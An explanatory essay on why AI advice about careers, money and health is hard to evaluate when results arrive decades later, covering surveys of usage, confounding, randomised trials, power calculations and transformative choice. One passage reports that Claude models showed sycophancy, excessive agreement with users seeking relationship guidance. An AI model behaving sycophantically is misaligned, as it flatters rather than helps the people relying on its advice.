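# Evaluating AI advice whose outcomes arrive decades later

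## What makes long-delayed advice hard to judge

Long-delayed advice is advice whose results appear years or decades after a person acts on it. Advice about careers, marriage, savings and health is often of this kind. People have always asked relatives, friends and professionals for such advice, and many now also ask AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both run on large language models, programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write answers to users' questions. Evaluating their advice means finding out whether it leaves people better off than they would otherwise have been. Nobody can yet have done this by watching the results of decisions that take thirty years to show their effects, because ChatGPT was released to the public only in 2022.

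In a hypothetical case, a 25-year-old office worker asks an AI system whether she should leave her job for a three-year nursing degree. The system recommends the degree, and she enrols. When she is 55, an evaluator looks at how her life has gone. The AI system is the *adviser*, a term that also covers a human careers counsellor whose advice is being evaluated. The *feedback delay* is the thirty years between the answer and the evaluation.

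Advice about the degree has none of the features that make advice about a computer fault easy to judge. When the same woman's laptop loses its sound, the adviser tells her to reinstall the audio driver, and five minutes later she knows whether it worked. If it didn't, she undoes the change and tries another fix on the same machine. Very little else has happened to the laptop in those five minutes, and the adviser is still the same program.

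### How many people ask

David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of a usage study that OpenAI published, says people use ChatGPT most for "practical guidance" (Marketplace, *What are people using AI chatbots for*, 2025). He means advice and instructions tailored to the person asking, including workout plans and career advice.

Figures for the more serious subjects come from several organisations that collected different data from different groups of people. The most direct figure on careers is in *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) by Jobs for the Future (JFF), an American organisation concerned with work and training. On money, Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* gives the results of a Gallup poll. The financial services firm Edward Jones commissioned the poll, according to Georgia CEO's *More than Half of Americans Report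 Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers health and emotional advice. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) of Elon University surveyed only people who use AI for emotional or social purposes, and the university's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* lists the life decisions those people discussed. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counted conversations instead of surveying people.

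| Source | Whom or what they counted | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFF | 3,020 people in the US aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Have turned to it for career advice | 27% |
| Kemp | US adults aged 21 and over who sought financial guidance in the past year; poll of 5,075 adults, March–April 2026 | Used it for that guidance | 18% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Medical advice; emotional support or advice | 20%; 10% |
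| Elon University | 1,000 US adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes, May 2026 | Career or education; major financial questions | 39%; 41% |
| Anthropic | About 639,000 Claude conversations, March–April 2026 | Personal guidance of any kind | about 6% |

These percentages are hard to compare because the surveys use different bases. Gallup's 18 percent covers only the three-quarters of American adults who had sought financial guidance from anyone, so it comes to about 13 or 14 percent of all adults. Elon's 39 percent covers a group that makes up 27 percent of adult internet users, so it comes to a little under 11 percent of those users. That is a minimum for career and education questions, because the researchers did not put the question to everyone else. Wording also affects the results. El Issa and Renter's *Data* describes a Harris Poll survey for the personal finance site NerdWallet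 in which 26 percent of Americans had used a chatbot to answer a personal finance question, a looser test than Gallup's. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) puts the share above half in both the United States and the United Kingdom, well above the other figures, but doesn't name the survey behind it.

Anthropic's 6 percent figure differs from the others because it counts only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, and leaves out requests for general information. Careers made up 26 percent of these conversations and personal finance 11 percent. An automated classifier selected the conversations and may have misclassified some, and Claude's users are not representative of the public.

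A cautious estimate is that between a tenth and a quarter of American adults have asked an AI system about their work or their money. Younger people are more likely to ask. Among people who sought financial guidance, about one in four Gen Z adults and millennials used AI, against 7 percent of baby boomers, so a 25-year-old is a fairly typical user. In JFF's survey, 14 percent of respondents said AI advice had significantly influenced their career decisions. None of these organisations separated decisions that play out over thirty years from small ones, so we don't know how many people have asked a question as large as the nursing one.

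### Four separate difficulties

Long-delayed advice is hard to judge because its early results can point the opposite way from its later ones. Suppose an AI advises a 25-year-old office worker to take a three-year nursing degree. Her office job pays 30,000 a year, the degree costs 30,000 in total, and nursing pays 38,000 a year. Ignoring pay rises, tax and interest, she gives up 90,000 in wages and pays 30,000 in fees, so she graduates at 28 with 120,000 less than if she had kept her job. She then earns 8,000 a year more than she would have in the office. She is still 104,000 behind at 30, draws level at 43, and is 96,000 ahead at 55. An evaluator who stopped at 30 would call the advice a costly mistake. Most research on AI advice covers far shorter periods, and after a few weeks the student would have barely started her degree. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues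 that developers should offer at least one version of their assistants that serves users' long-term well-being, defines long-horizon outcomes as effects that can show up over "days, weeks, or longer".

Over thirty years, other events can also affect the outcome. Hospitals may raise nurses' pay or freeze it. She may marry, divorce, inherit a house or hurt her back, and any of these could affect her savings and happiness more than her choice of career did. Comparing her with people who stayed in offices does not remove the problem, because people who leave a salary to retrain may already have more savings or richer parents, or be more willing to take risks. *Confounding* means that a difference in outcomes comes from who received or followed the advice, or from other causes, rather than from the advice itself.

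Gallup's poll shows how large such differences can be. Gallup sorted adults by how well their finances supported the life they wanted. Among the "financially fulfilled" who sought guidance, 60 percent had worked with a professional financial adviser and 15 percent had used AI. Among the "financially stressed" the figures were 14 percent and 21 percent. People with money can pay for an adviser, and people without it are more likely to try whatever is free. A simple comparison of advisers' clients with AI users would therefore make it look as if human advisers made people comfortable and AI made them anxious, even if neither did. Kemp similarly cautions that fulfilment is not simply the product of having an adviser.

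She can also live the decision only once. The sums above were based on the office job continuing to pay 30,000 a year, but nobody knows whether it would have. The firm might have closed, or she might have ended up running it. No one can observe the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same person under different advice or none. Asking her does not help much either. El Issa and Renter report that, of the Americans who told NerdWallet's pollsters they had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, 39 percent said it had helped their finances and 29 percent said it had hurt them. Each of those people was comparing their life with a guess about one they did not have. Anthropic also concedes that its researchers cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

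An evaluator can estimate an *average effect*, the mean difference in outcome that the advice makes across a group. The usual tool is a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who gets which advice. Imagine 1,000 office workers who are considering nursing. A coin toss decides whether each gets an answer in favour of the degree or one in favour of staying. The two groups should then have roughly equal numbers of bold, rich and healthy people, so the evaluator can attribute a difference in their average outcomes at age 55 to the advice. Some of that difference may still be due to chance, but less so in larger groups. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial of this general kind that the UK AI Security Institute ran on real people, with a follow-up after two to three weeks.

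We still can't tell much about one woman from an average. If the group with the pro-nursing answer ends up 20,000 richer on average, everyone may have gained 20,000, or half may have gained 100,000 while the other half lost 60,000. Workers also differ in *adherence*, or whether they did what the advice recommended. Some will read a strong case for the degree and stay where they are, while others will enrol against the advice. The gap between the two groups therefore measures the effect of receiving the answer, which may be much smaller than the effect of becoming a nurse.

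The adviser and the world both change before the outcome arrives. A woman who is 25 in 2026 turns 55 in 2056, and the model that answered her will almost certainly be long out of use by then. Even consecutive versions of a model can behave differently. Anthropic found that when people wanted guidance on relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 showed sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The company adds that many things change at once between models, so it is hard to attribute the drop to any single change in training.

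Nursing will have changed as well, including the fees, the pay, the retirement age and the work on the ward. The people who ask AI for advice will also have changed. According to Pew Research Center, 18 percent of American adults said they had used ChatGPT in 2023 and 44 percent said they used it in 2026, though the wording of the question changed in between. Anyone judging the advice in 2056 would therefore be assessing an adviser that is no longer available, and what it told early users about a labour market that no longer exists. People could still learn from the result which kinds of advice hold up, but it would be weak evidence about the quality of whatever adviser they are using by then.

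Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. A perfect randomised trial deals with confounding but still takes thirty years. If the evaluator could see now how the nurse is doing at 55, the delay would be gone, but the evaluator still couldn't see how she would have done in an office career.

### Training and testing

The delay causes different problems for testing a model and for training it. *Testing* measures a model's answers to questions without changing the model. *Training* adjusts the numbers inside the model to make some answers more likely and others less likely. A tester who waits thirty years for outcomes can judge the model soundly, but by then the model is old. A developer has no outcomes to train on during those thirty years, and so uses signals that arrive sooner.

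People's opinions of the answers are one such signal. In preference training, people say which of two or more answers to the same question they prefer, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like those. Anderson and colleagues think this works well where a person can judge success immediately, such as whether code runs.

A rater comparing answers to the nursing question might see one that encourages the worker and another that asks about her savings and her tolerance for night shifts. The choice between them is an *immediate rating*, a judgement made at the end of the conversation, before any consequence is known. The rating may be shrewd, but it contains no information about how her life turned out by 55. If that outcome were eventually known, it would still be hard to use, because one conversation at 25 is a small part of what makes a life go well or badly over the next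 30 years. Anderson and colleagues describe this difficulty as a credit-assignment problem, in which someone must work out which of many earlier choices deserves credit for a distant outcome. They note that feedback becomes sparser and noisier as the horizon grows.

### The order of the evaluator's work

Before anyone receives advice, the evaluator has to decide what will count as success at age 55, what other advice to compare the AI's advice with, and how many people the comparison needs. The evaluator then has to separate the effect of the advice from the differences between people who take it and people who do not, and keep in touch with both groups for decades. Models, people and the times all change during those decades, so the evaluator also has to keep each test comparable with the last.

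Hardly anyone who builds or uses an AI adviser can wait decades to see how its advice turns out, so evaluators need substitutes for the final outcomes. They can estimate late outcomes from early ones, test the advice using simulated lives and forecasts, or grade the reasoning in an answer without knowing the outcome. Developers can then ask which of these measures is good enough to train on, and evaluators can ask what conclusions about such advice are justified today.

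## Choosing the outcome, the comparison and the number of people

The evaluator should publish the chosen outcome, comparison and number of people before anyone receives an answer to the nursing question. Researchers call this preregistration. Someone who picks the outcome after seeing the results can nearly always find one on which the advice did well. If the advice had no effect and the evaluator tested five unrelated outcomes, each with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be 23 percent.

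### Outcomes that disagree

On the earlier figures, the nurse at 55 is 96,000 ahead of where the office job would have left her, so the advice succeeded on earnings. Years of lifting patients have hurt her back, so it failed on health. She rates her life at 7 out of 10, about the same as office workers her age. She regrets the night shifts she worked while her children were small. Before she asked for advice, she wrote down that she wanted to do useful work and to own a flat by 35. She has done useful work, but at 35 she was still 64,000 behind and renting.

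An evaluator could defend any of these measures. Earnings are fairly easy to check from tax records, but advice to a woman who knowingly took lower pay for work she liked would be judged wrong on earnings. Psychologists have established questionnaires for life satisfaction. Anderson and colleagues suggest two of them, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, alongside measures specific to the decision. They want to measure how well a life goes in the long run, which can differ from how it feels at the moment, as when an athlete is in pain and proud of it. Regret is harder to interpret, because the person has to compare their life with one they never lived. The person's own goals come closest to what they wanted help with. But people often set vague or easy goals, and an adviser could talk someone into easier ones, so the evaluator needs to record the goals before the conversation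 starts.

All these measures concern only her. Anderson and colleagues point out that developers who optimise for the current user's satisfaction mostly don't see the effects on other people. The advice may leave her patients better off and her children worse off, and the evaluator has to decide at the start whether to count those effects.

Real programmes do produce mixed results. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. They were randomly assigned either to talk to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model or to answer nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies (224 people completed it), those who had talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful. They were also more flexible about careers, and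 a month later they were exploring a wider range of them. All the differences were small. The trial's own report contains no judgement on whether the extra flexibility was good or bad, and a one-month follow-up could hardly have settled it. Doubt could hinder someone whose course application is due on Friday but help someone who is about to train for a job she would hate. Nepal and colleagues found the most doubt among people whom the agent had pressed hardest to decide, though the trial did not vary this pressure experimentally.

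An evaluator can avoid choosing a single outcome by combining several measures. Luettgau and colleagues merged ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had chatted about hobbies, but the gap had gone two to three weeks later. In a combined score, a gain in one part can cancel a loss in another, as might happen with our nurse's money and her back, so an evaluator who uses one should also report its parts.

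### Choices that change the chooser

A harder problem arises when the choice changes the person who will later judge it. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (L. A. Paul, 2015) examines the decision to have a first child. Under standard decision theory, a person lists the possible results of each option, gives each a value, multiplies that value by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Paul argues that would-be parents can't give the results a value if they base their choice on what parenthood would be like for them.

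Paul borrows a story from another philosopher, Frank Jackson, about a scientist called Mary. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and she learns what red looks like only when she sees it. Paul thinks someone who has never had a child is in Mary's position. They can learn what it is like only by having one, so they can't know the value of the experience beforehand. The experience may also replace their core preferences, so that they no longer want what they wanted when they made the choice. Paul calls an experience that does both *transformative*. She concludes that it isn't rational to decide whether to have a child by imagining what having one would be like.

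Nursing is a milder case than parenthood, though Preposterous Universe's introduction to an interview with Paul lists graduate school alongside marriage and having a child. A young woman who has never washed a dying patient may not know how doing so will affect her, and ten years of nursing could change what she cares about.

For an evaluator, the main difficulty in Paul's argument is the change in preferences, because it leaves two sets of values to judge by. Philosophers have written mostly about the other part, the ignorance beforehand, which is also the focus of Villiger's overview. That part isn't a problem for the evaluator, who arrives when the nurse is 55 and doesn't have to foresee anything. Suppose the nurse cares only about free evenings and useful work. Nursing gives her 4 out of 10 for evenings and 9 for usefulness, and the office would have given her 7 and 4.

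| Priorities used | Weight on evenings | Weight on usefulness | Nursing | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at 25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| Hers at 55, as a nurse | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| An equal mix of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The advice was a mistake by her priorities at 25 but excellent by her priorities at 55. If she had stayed in the office and kept her old priorities, she would have been glad of that too. Asking contented nurses doesn't solve this problem. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends and relatives have all become vampires and say it is wonderful. The friends and relatives are sincere, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires.

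The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects many replies to Paul. Several philosophers say that people can learn a good deal beforehand. Elizabeth Harman thinks that looking after a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Nathaniel Sharadin adds that anyone can know about the lost sleep and the cost. The office worker could likewise spend a month as a care assistant. Paul replies to Harman that someone who has learned enough this way has already been through the transformation. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that has delighted everyone who looked inside. You could reasonably look too, without knowing what you would see. Paul replies that you would then be relying on other people's valuations, when a choice this personal should rest on your own. Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, denies that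 choices are especially difficult when a later experience changes the person, and thinks standard accounts of rational choice can handle such cases.

Richard Pettigrew's reply is the most useful for an evaluator. He would estimate how people's preferences tend to change after an experience, then combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves into one weighted total. The equal mix in the table is a crude version of this. Paul objects that this treats a future self like a third party, and that it needs a common scale for comparing different selves' satisfaction. The weights are also a matter of judgement. With 70 percent of the total on her priorities at 25, nursing would still score higher, by 6.1 to 5.7, but with 90 percent it would score lower. R. A. Briggs proposes counting the preferences a person actually comes to have and ignoring those she would have had in another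 life. That works for one person looking back, but in a trial the nurses and the office workers would judge by different standards, and both might report success.

People also adapt to their circumstances even when their values stay the same. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people got used to improvements, so that early gains in well-being did not always last. If nurses and office workers both rate their lives at 7, the choice may have made little difference, or a large one that both groups have stopped noticing. Advice that left a nurse with a bad back harmed her even if she is now as content as she was without one, because she would still pay to have it mended and she suffered while she was getting used to it. Asking every year would pick up some of that suffering, since it would show that a woman who spent ten years at 5 before reaching 7 had a worse time than one who was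 at 7 throughout.

The advice may shift people's values before they act on it. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a preregistered study of 200 adults who wrote advice on other people's dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Those who first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini showed a temporary shift in priorities towards personal concerns. Nobody knows whether repeated advice has a lasting effect on priorities, but this finding is another reason to record the worker's priorities before she asks her question.

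On this evidence, the best main outcome is progress towards her original goals, because the adviser could know those goals and can fairly be judged on them. The evaluator should also report earnings, health and yearly life satisfaction separately, and score her life again by the priorities she holds at 55. If the two scores differ, readers need to see both, because the evaluator cannot calculate whether her original goals or her later priorities were right.

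### Compared with what

Holland (1986) stresses in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The question "Did the AI's advice help?" is therefore incomplete until the evaluator specifies what the comparison group received.

| The other group gets | The difference shows |
|---|---|
| No advice | Whether the AI's answer improved on what people would have done anyway |
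| Advice from a careers counsellor | Whether the AI or the counsellor did better, though both may have done harm |
| Advice from another model | Which model to use, though both may be useless |
| A chat with the same model about hobbies | Whether the advice added anything to a friendly conversation |
| The same questions on a written form | Whether an adviser who replies adds anything to thinking alone |

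The same adviser can do well on one line of this table and badly on another. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, half of the people who received personal advice talked to a version of GPT-4o that had their personal details and questionnaire answers. They followed its advice slightly more often than the other half, whose version lacked this information (77.7 percent against 73.6), and their well-being was slightly better two to three weeks later. A developer choosing between the two versions would pick the personalised one, but the people who used it ended up no better off than people who had a chat about hobbies.

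The chatbot also gave advice in the hobby conversations, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and 59.5 percent of the hobby group later said they had followed its advice. Following advice was associated with better well-being about equally strongly in both groups. Because everybody in the trial talked to a chatbot, we can't tell from the result whether talking to one was better than doing nothing. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used a similar comparison over 28 days, in which researchers told people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked with ChatGPT. More than 40 percent of conversations in the personal group counted as emotional support, and far fewer did in the other groups, so the instructions did change what people talked about.

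Written reflection costs little and is a demanding comparison. The people in Nepal and colleagues' trial who wrote alone ended up more settled than those who talked to the agent. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people rated their happiness just after either chatting with an AI or journaling on the same topics, and ratings were higher after the chat. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their findings don't conflict. An evaluator who had measured only happiness after each session might have thought the career agent was working well. *Deflecting the Value Compass* gave its comparison group a fixed AI-written answer to the same dilemma, which separates the effect of a live conversation from that of reading AI text.

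Studies that compare AI with human advisers can choose very different people for the comparison. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared AI answers with the top-voted replies on the discussion site Reddit, which represent the best of a crowd. The experts ranked the AI's answers higher. They also preferred GPT-4o to its successor GPT-5 on nearly every measure, so a newer model won't necessarily do better against human advisers. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary people instead. Participants had to decide how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed it first with an AI, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

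People rated the AI as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers by about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which is a very large difference. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and chance could explain these small gaps. One likely reason donations were so similar is that both kinds of adviser suggested almost the same amount, around £36, when they suggested one at all. Only 64 percent of those who talked to a person believed they had, but the results were much the same among believers alone. The human advisers were untrained strangers who typed about 65 words each, and a careers counsellor with an hour to talk might have done much better.

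For the nursing question, the comparison should match the decision somebody has to make. A developer deciding whether to release a new model should compare it with the old one. A government deciding whether to pay for careers counsellors should compare the AI with the counsellors. A worker deciding whether to ask the AI needs a comparison with the "no advice" group. Over thirty years, this group will be going without only the study's advice, since nobody can stop its members from asking their parents or another chatbot.

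### One life for each person

To define the effect of a choice on one person, Holland writes *Y*(*u*, *t*) for the outcome of person *u* under a treatment *t*, and *Y*(*u*, *c*) for the same person's outcome under the alternative *c*. The effect on that person is

*Y*(*u*, *t*) − *Y*(*u*, *c*)

One of the two terms is always the counterfactual, so nobody can observe both. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

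Sometimes a scientist can get round the problem by testing the same thing twice. Holland's example is a light switch. You flick it on, the light comes on, and you feel sure the switch did it because the room was dark a second ago. He names two assumptions behind that confidence. *Temporal stability* means that the response doesn't depend on when you test, and *causal transience* means that the earlier test doesn't affect the later one.

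Doctors rely on the same assumptions in trials on a single patient. A man with poor sleep might take a pill in some weeks and a dummy pill in others, in random order, without knowing which is which. If he repeatedly sleeps an hour longer in the weeks with the real pill, the doctor has good evidence that it helps him in particular. The method works when the condition is fairly steady, the drug acts quickly and its effect wears off before the next week begins. A treatment that cured him permanently in the first week would ruin the trial, because he would then sleep well whichever pill he took.

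A nursing degree meets none of these conditions. Its effects take decades to appear, and the labour market changes in the meantime. She can't undo the treatment by leaving nursing at 31, because she would return to the office six years older, having paid fees, lost wages and gained a qualification. Some of an adviser's smaller suggestions are reversible, such as a revision timetable or a weekly budget, and an evaluator could test those on one person. The tests would show whether the adviser is good at timetables and budgets, but not whether she should have become a nurse.

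The evaluator also can't find another person who is the same in every way that matters. Holland calls the assumption that such a match exists *unit homogeneity*, and it is reasonable for carefully made pieces of laboratory equipment. But even identical twins have different friends, partners and bosses by 25. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the average effect over many people instead of the effect on one person.

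### How many people

Savings at 55 vary widely from person to person, so two groups of workers would differ somewhat by chance even if both had received the same advice. The *standard deviation* measures how much people vary, and the *standardised effect*, *d*, is the average effect divided by the standard deviation. If savings at 55 have a standard deviation of 200,000, advice that adds 20,000 on average has a *d* of 0.10.

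With *n* people in each group, the difference between the group averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), in the same units as *d*. This is the *standard error*, and it shrinks as the groups grow. By convention, the evaluator declares an effect only when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the advice does nothing, chance will produce a difference that large 5 percent of the time. This is a two-sided test because a difference in either direction counts.

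The evaluator also wants a good chance of noticing an effect that is real. That chance is the *power* of the trial, and most researchers aim for 80 percent. The observed difference will scatter around the true one, and 80 percent of the time it will land above a point 0.84 standard errors below the truth. For that point to sit at the 1.96 threshold, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. So

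*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*)

and therefore

*n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

To detect an effect of 0.10, the evaluator needs 15.7 / 0.01 = 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in all. Halving the effect to 0.05 quadruples the number needed, to 15.7 / 0.0025 = 6,280 per group, or 12,560 in all.

The imagined trial of 1,000 office workers was therefore too small. With 500 in each group, it would have had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an average gain of 20,000. The donation trial had a similar limit. Maier and colleagues recruited 150 people per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations, or roughly £8 on their data. The gap between the AI group and the no-advice group was £4.60, so advice could have lowered donations by that much without the trial reliably detecting it. The researchers call their evidence for no difference weak to moderate.

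Evaluators can reduce the number of people they need by adjusting for measurements taken at the start. If a starting measurement has a correlation of *r* with the outcome, adjusting for it multiplies *n* by 1 − *r*². In the donation trial, the participants who received advice had named an amount before the conversation. The test statistic for this group implies that the first amount accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the final amount, so adjusting for it would cut the required number by about two-thirds. But those two measurements were only minutes apart. Savings at 25 probably predict savings at 55 much less well, and with a correlation of 0.3 the required number falls only from 1,570 to about 1,430.

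Testing more comparisons requires more people. An evaluator who wanted all five comparisons in the table above would need six groups. A simple way to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent is to allow each of the five tests 1 percent. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors, and detecting an effect of 0.10 then requires about 2,340 people per group, or about 14,000 altogether. The trial needs still more people if many ignore the advice, because that shrinks the effect. Most evaluators will have to pick one or two comparisons and one main outcome.

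### What the average leaves unknown

How useful an average is depends on who is asking. In Holland's example, a state education director choosing one reading programme for every first-grader wants the best average. So does a developer whose model will answer the nursing question thousands of times. A parent wants to know about one child, and Holland warns that if effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to that child "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

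Even a perfect trial can't show how many people the advice harmed. Suppose 60 percent of the workers who got the AI's advice are satisfied with their careers at 55, against 50 percent of those who didn't. The advice may have made 10 percent of workers satisfied who otherwise wouldn't have been, and hurt nobody. Or it may have helped 50 percent and hurt 40 percent. Both possibilities produce the same two percentages, and a larger trial would only make the estimates of those percentages more precise.

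Luettgau and colleagues looked for individual harm by counting people whose depression or anxiety scores got markedly worse or crossed the level that clinicians treat as a warning. About 6 to 8 percent did, with similar rates for personal advice and hobby chat. This suggests that personal advice didn't increase the overall number of people who got worse, but it can't rule out that the advice made some people worse and prevented a similar number from getting worse.

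The evaluator can also estimate the effect separately for different kinds of people, such as workers with and without savings, which Holland recommends as a partial check on whether the effect is constant. If the groups' effects differ, the advice doesn't affect everyone alike, and if they match, a constant effect is more plausible but not proved. But the evaluator again needs 6,280 people per group to detect a difference of 0.10 between the effects in two equal halves of the sample, four times as many as for an overall effect of 0.10.

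The worker may differ from her subgroup in some way that matters, however finely the evaluator divides the sample. Sarah Moss makes this point with an example about childbirth, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who refuse an epidural do, a pregnant woman who hasn't decided about the epidural doesn't know which figure applies to her. A 25-year-old who reads that nursing degrees pay off on average is in the same position if she has a weak back, or a manager who was about to promote her. Her own result at 55 won't show whether the advice was good either, since good advice can turn out badly by chance.

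## Separating the effect of advice from the people who take it

Suppose an evaluator traces 2,000 people whom an AI system encouraged to take a nursing degree at 25. At 55, the 1,000 who enrolled are doing better than the 1,000 who stayed in their office jobs. The degree may have caused the difference, but the difference may also be due to confounding, where something that made people more likely to enroll also made them more likely to do well later.

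### Where confounding enters

Office workers who ask about nursing may be bored, underpaid or already keen on nursing, while most contented office workers never ask. Comparing the two groups therefore partly compares restless people with settled ones.

Luettgau and colleagues point out that a person's motivation or personality may affect how they talk to a chatbot, and therefore what it replies, as well as how likely they are to follow the reply. For example, one worker might write that she has wanted to be a nurse since her grandmother's last illness and has saved 20,000, while another might write that he hates his manager and wonders whether nursing pays.

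A sensible adviser would encourage the first of those two workers and tell the second to wait, so the people it encourages would already have better prospects in nursing. Doctors create the opposite pattern when they give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, which makes those drugs appear linked to early death. As an adviser gets better at judging people, simply comparing people who got different advice becomes a worse way to measure whether the advice helped them.

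Some people are more likely to follow advice than others. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to report following what GPT-4o suggested. The researchers don't know why. When the advice is about a degree, savings and family support probably also affect who follows it.

Other events also affect the outcome over those thirty years. A recession distorts the comparison little if it hits nurses and office workers equally, but it may hit one group harder, especially if the two groups live in different towns. Some later events result from the choice itself. If she hurts her back lifting patients, the degree led to the injury, and an evaluator who controls for health at 40 would remove part of the effect they set out to measure. It is safer to adjust only for things recorded before she received her answer.

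### Advice that makes itself look right

Advice can change how other people treat the person who receives it. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) describes a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they leave bigger tips, and he concludes that he was right. He could test his judgement by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well. But if his judgement is good, the test will lose him money, so he has a reason not to run it.

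The same thing could happen with nursing. A college might give a mentor to every applicant whom an AI adviser recommends. If having a mentor raises the graduation rate from 60 to 80 percent, the recommended students would graduate more often even if the adviser had picked them at random, and the college would wrongly conclude that the adviser could predict who would do well. To test whether it can, the college would have to assign mentors by lottery, regardless of the recommendations. The adviser may also provide extra help itself, by writing a budget and a revision plan for the people it encouraged. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whether that help counts as part of the advice.

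Einhorn and Hogarth also discuss outcomes that nobody sees. An employer can't find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, and nobody will find out how the workers whom the adviser told to stay in their current jobs would have done as nurses. Their 1978 model combined these missing outcomes with the effects of treatment, the overall success rate and the share of candidates accepted. In the model, people with poor judgement got enough positive feedback to become confident in their judgement under a wide range of conditions.

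A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If the adviser tells a worker that she will struggle with drug calculations, she may hire a tutor and pass, and the warning will look mistaken even though it helped her. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat predictions about people as interventions, for reasons like this. They write about the software that institutions use to make decisions about students, patients and defendants, and they want evaluators to ask what happened to those people as well as whether the predictions were accurate.

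### A large gap with no effect behind it

An invented example shows how far confounding can mislead. Suppose motivated people do well 70 percent of the time and others 40 percent, whether or not they follow the advice. Motivated people are also more likely to follow it, so they make up 80 percent of followers and 20 percent of non-followers.

| | 1,000 followers | 1,000 non-followers |
|---|---|---|
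| Motivated people | 800, of whom 560 do well | 200, of whom 140 do well |
| Others | 200, of whom 80 do well | 800, of whom 320 do well |
| Everyone | 640 do well (64%) | 460 do well (46%) |

The followers are ahead by 18 percentage points, but the advice caused none of that gap. A larger sample would not help, because with a million people in each column the gap would still be 18 points and the evaluator would be more certain of it.

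If the evaluator knew who was motivated, the problem would disappear, because motivated followers and non-followers both do well 70 percent of the time. But motivation is hard to measure. Suppose a fairly good questionnaire classifies 80 percent of people correctly. Among those it labels as motivated, 68 percent of followers and 55 percent of non-followers do well. Among those it labels as unmotivated, the figures are 55 and 42 percent. Adjusting for the questionnaire's results reduces the false effect only from 18 points to 13.

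### Randomising the advice

An evaluator can randomly assign people to read either an honest case for the degree or an honest case for staying in their jobs, as in the imagined trial of 1,000 office workers, but cannot randomly assign them to quit. This is fair only to workers who could reasonably choose either option, so the evaluator should exclude anyone who clearly shouldn't take the degree.

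In the invented example, half of all the people are motivated. Random assignment would put about equal numbers of them in each group, so 55 percent of each group would do well and the evaluator would correctly find no difference.

The gap between the two groups' average outcomes is the effect of being assigned the advice, which statisticians call the *intention-to-treat effect*. The evaluator must count everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including people who ignored the advice, even though it can hardly have helped them. Dropping those people would compare only the followers, 64 percent of whom do well, with the whole of the other group, 55 percent of whom do well, and produce a false gain of 9 points.

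Assignment is usually the right thing to measure for a developer, because real users ignore advice too. An undecided worker would rather know what the degree did for the people who took it because of the advice. Suppose 60 percent of those who read the case for nursing enrol, against 40 percent of those who read the case for staying. At 55 the first group has 4,000 more in savings on average. If the whole difference comes from the extra 20 percent who enrolled, each of them gained an average of 4,000 / 0.20 = 20,000. In general:

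effect on those moved = difference in average outcome / difference in the share who acted

Economists call this the Wald estimator. It estimates a *local average treatment effect*, where "local" means that the effect applies only to people whose choices the advice changed, which excludes someone who would have become a nurse anyway.

People have to receive their answers at random, and the answers have to change what a reasonable number of them do, or the evaluator will be dividing by almost zero. The answer must also affect the outcome only by changing who enrols. This is doubtful for an AI adviser, which might recommend a nursing degree and also suggest building up savings first. A worker who never enrols might still follow the advice to save, and the calculation would then count her extra savings as an effect of the degree.

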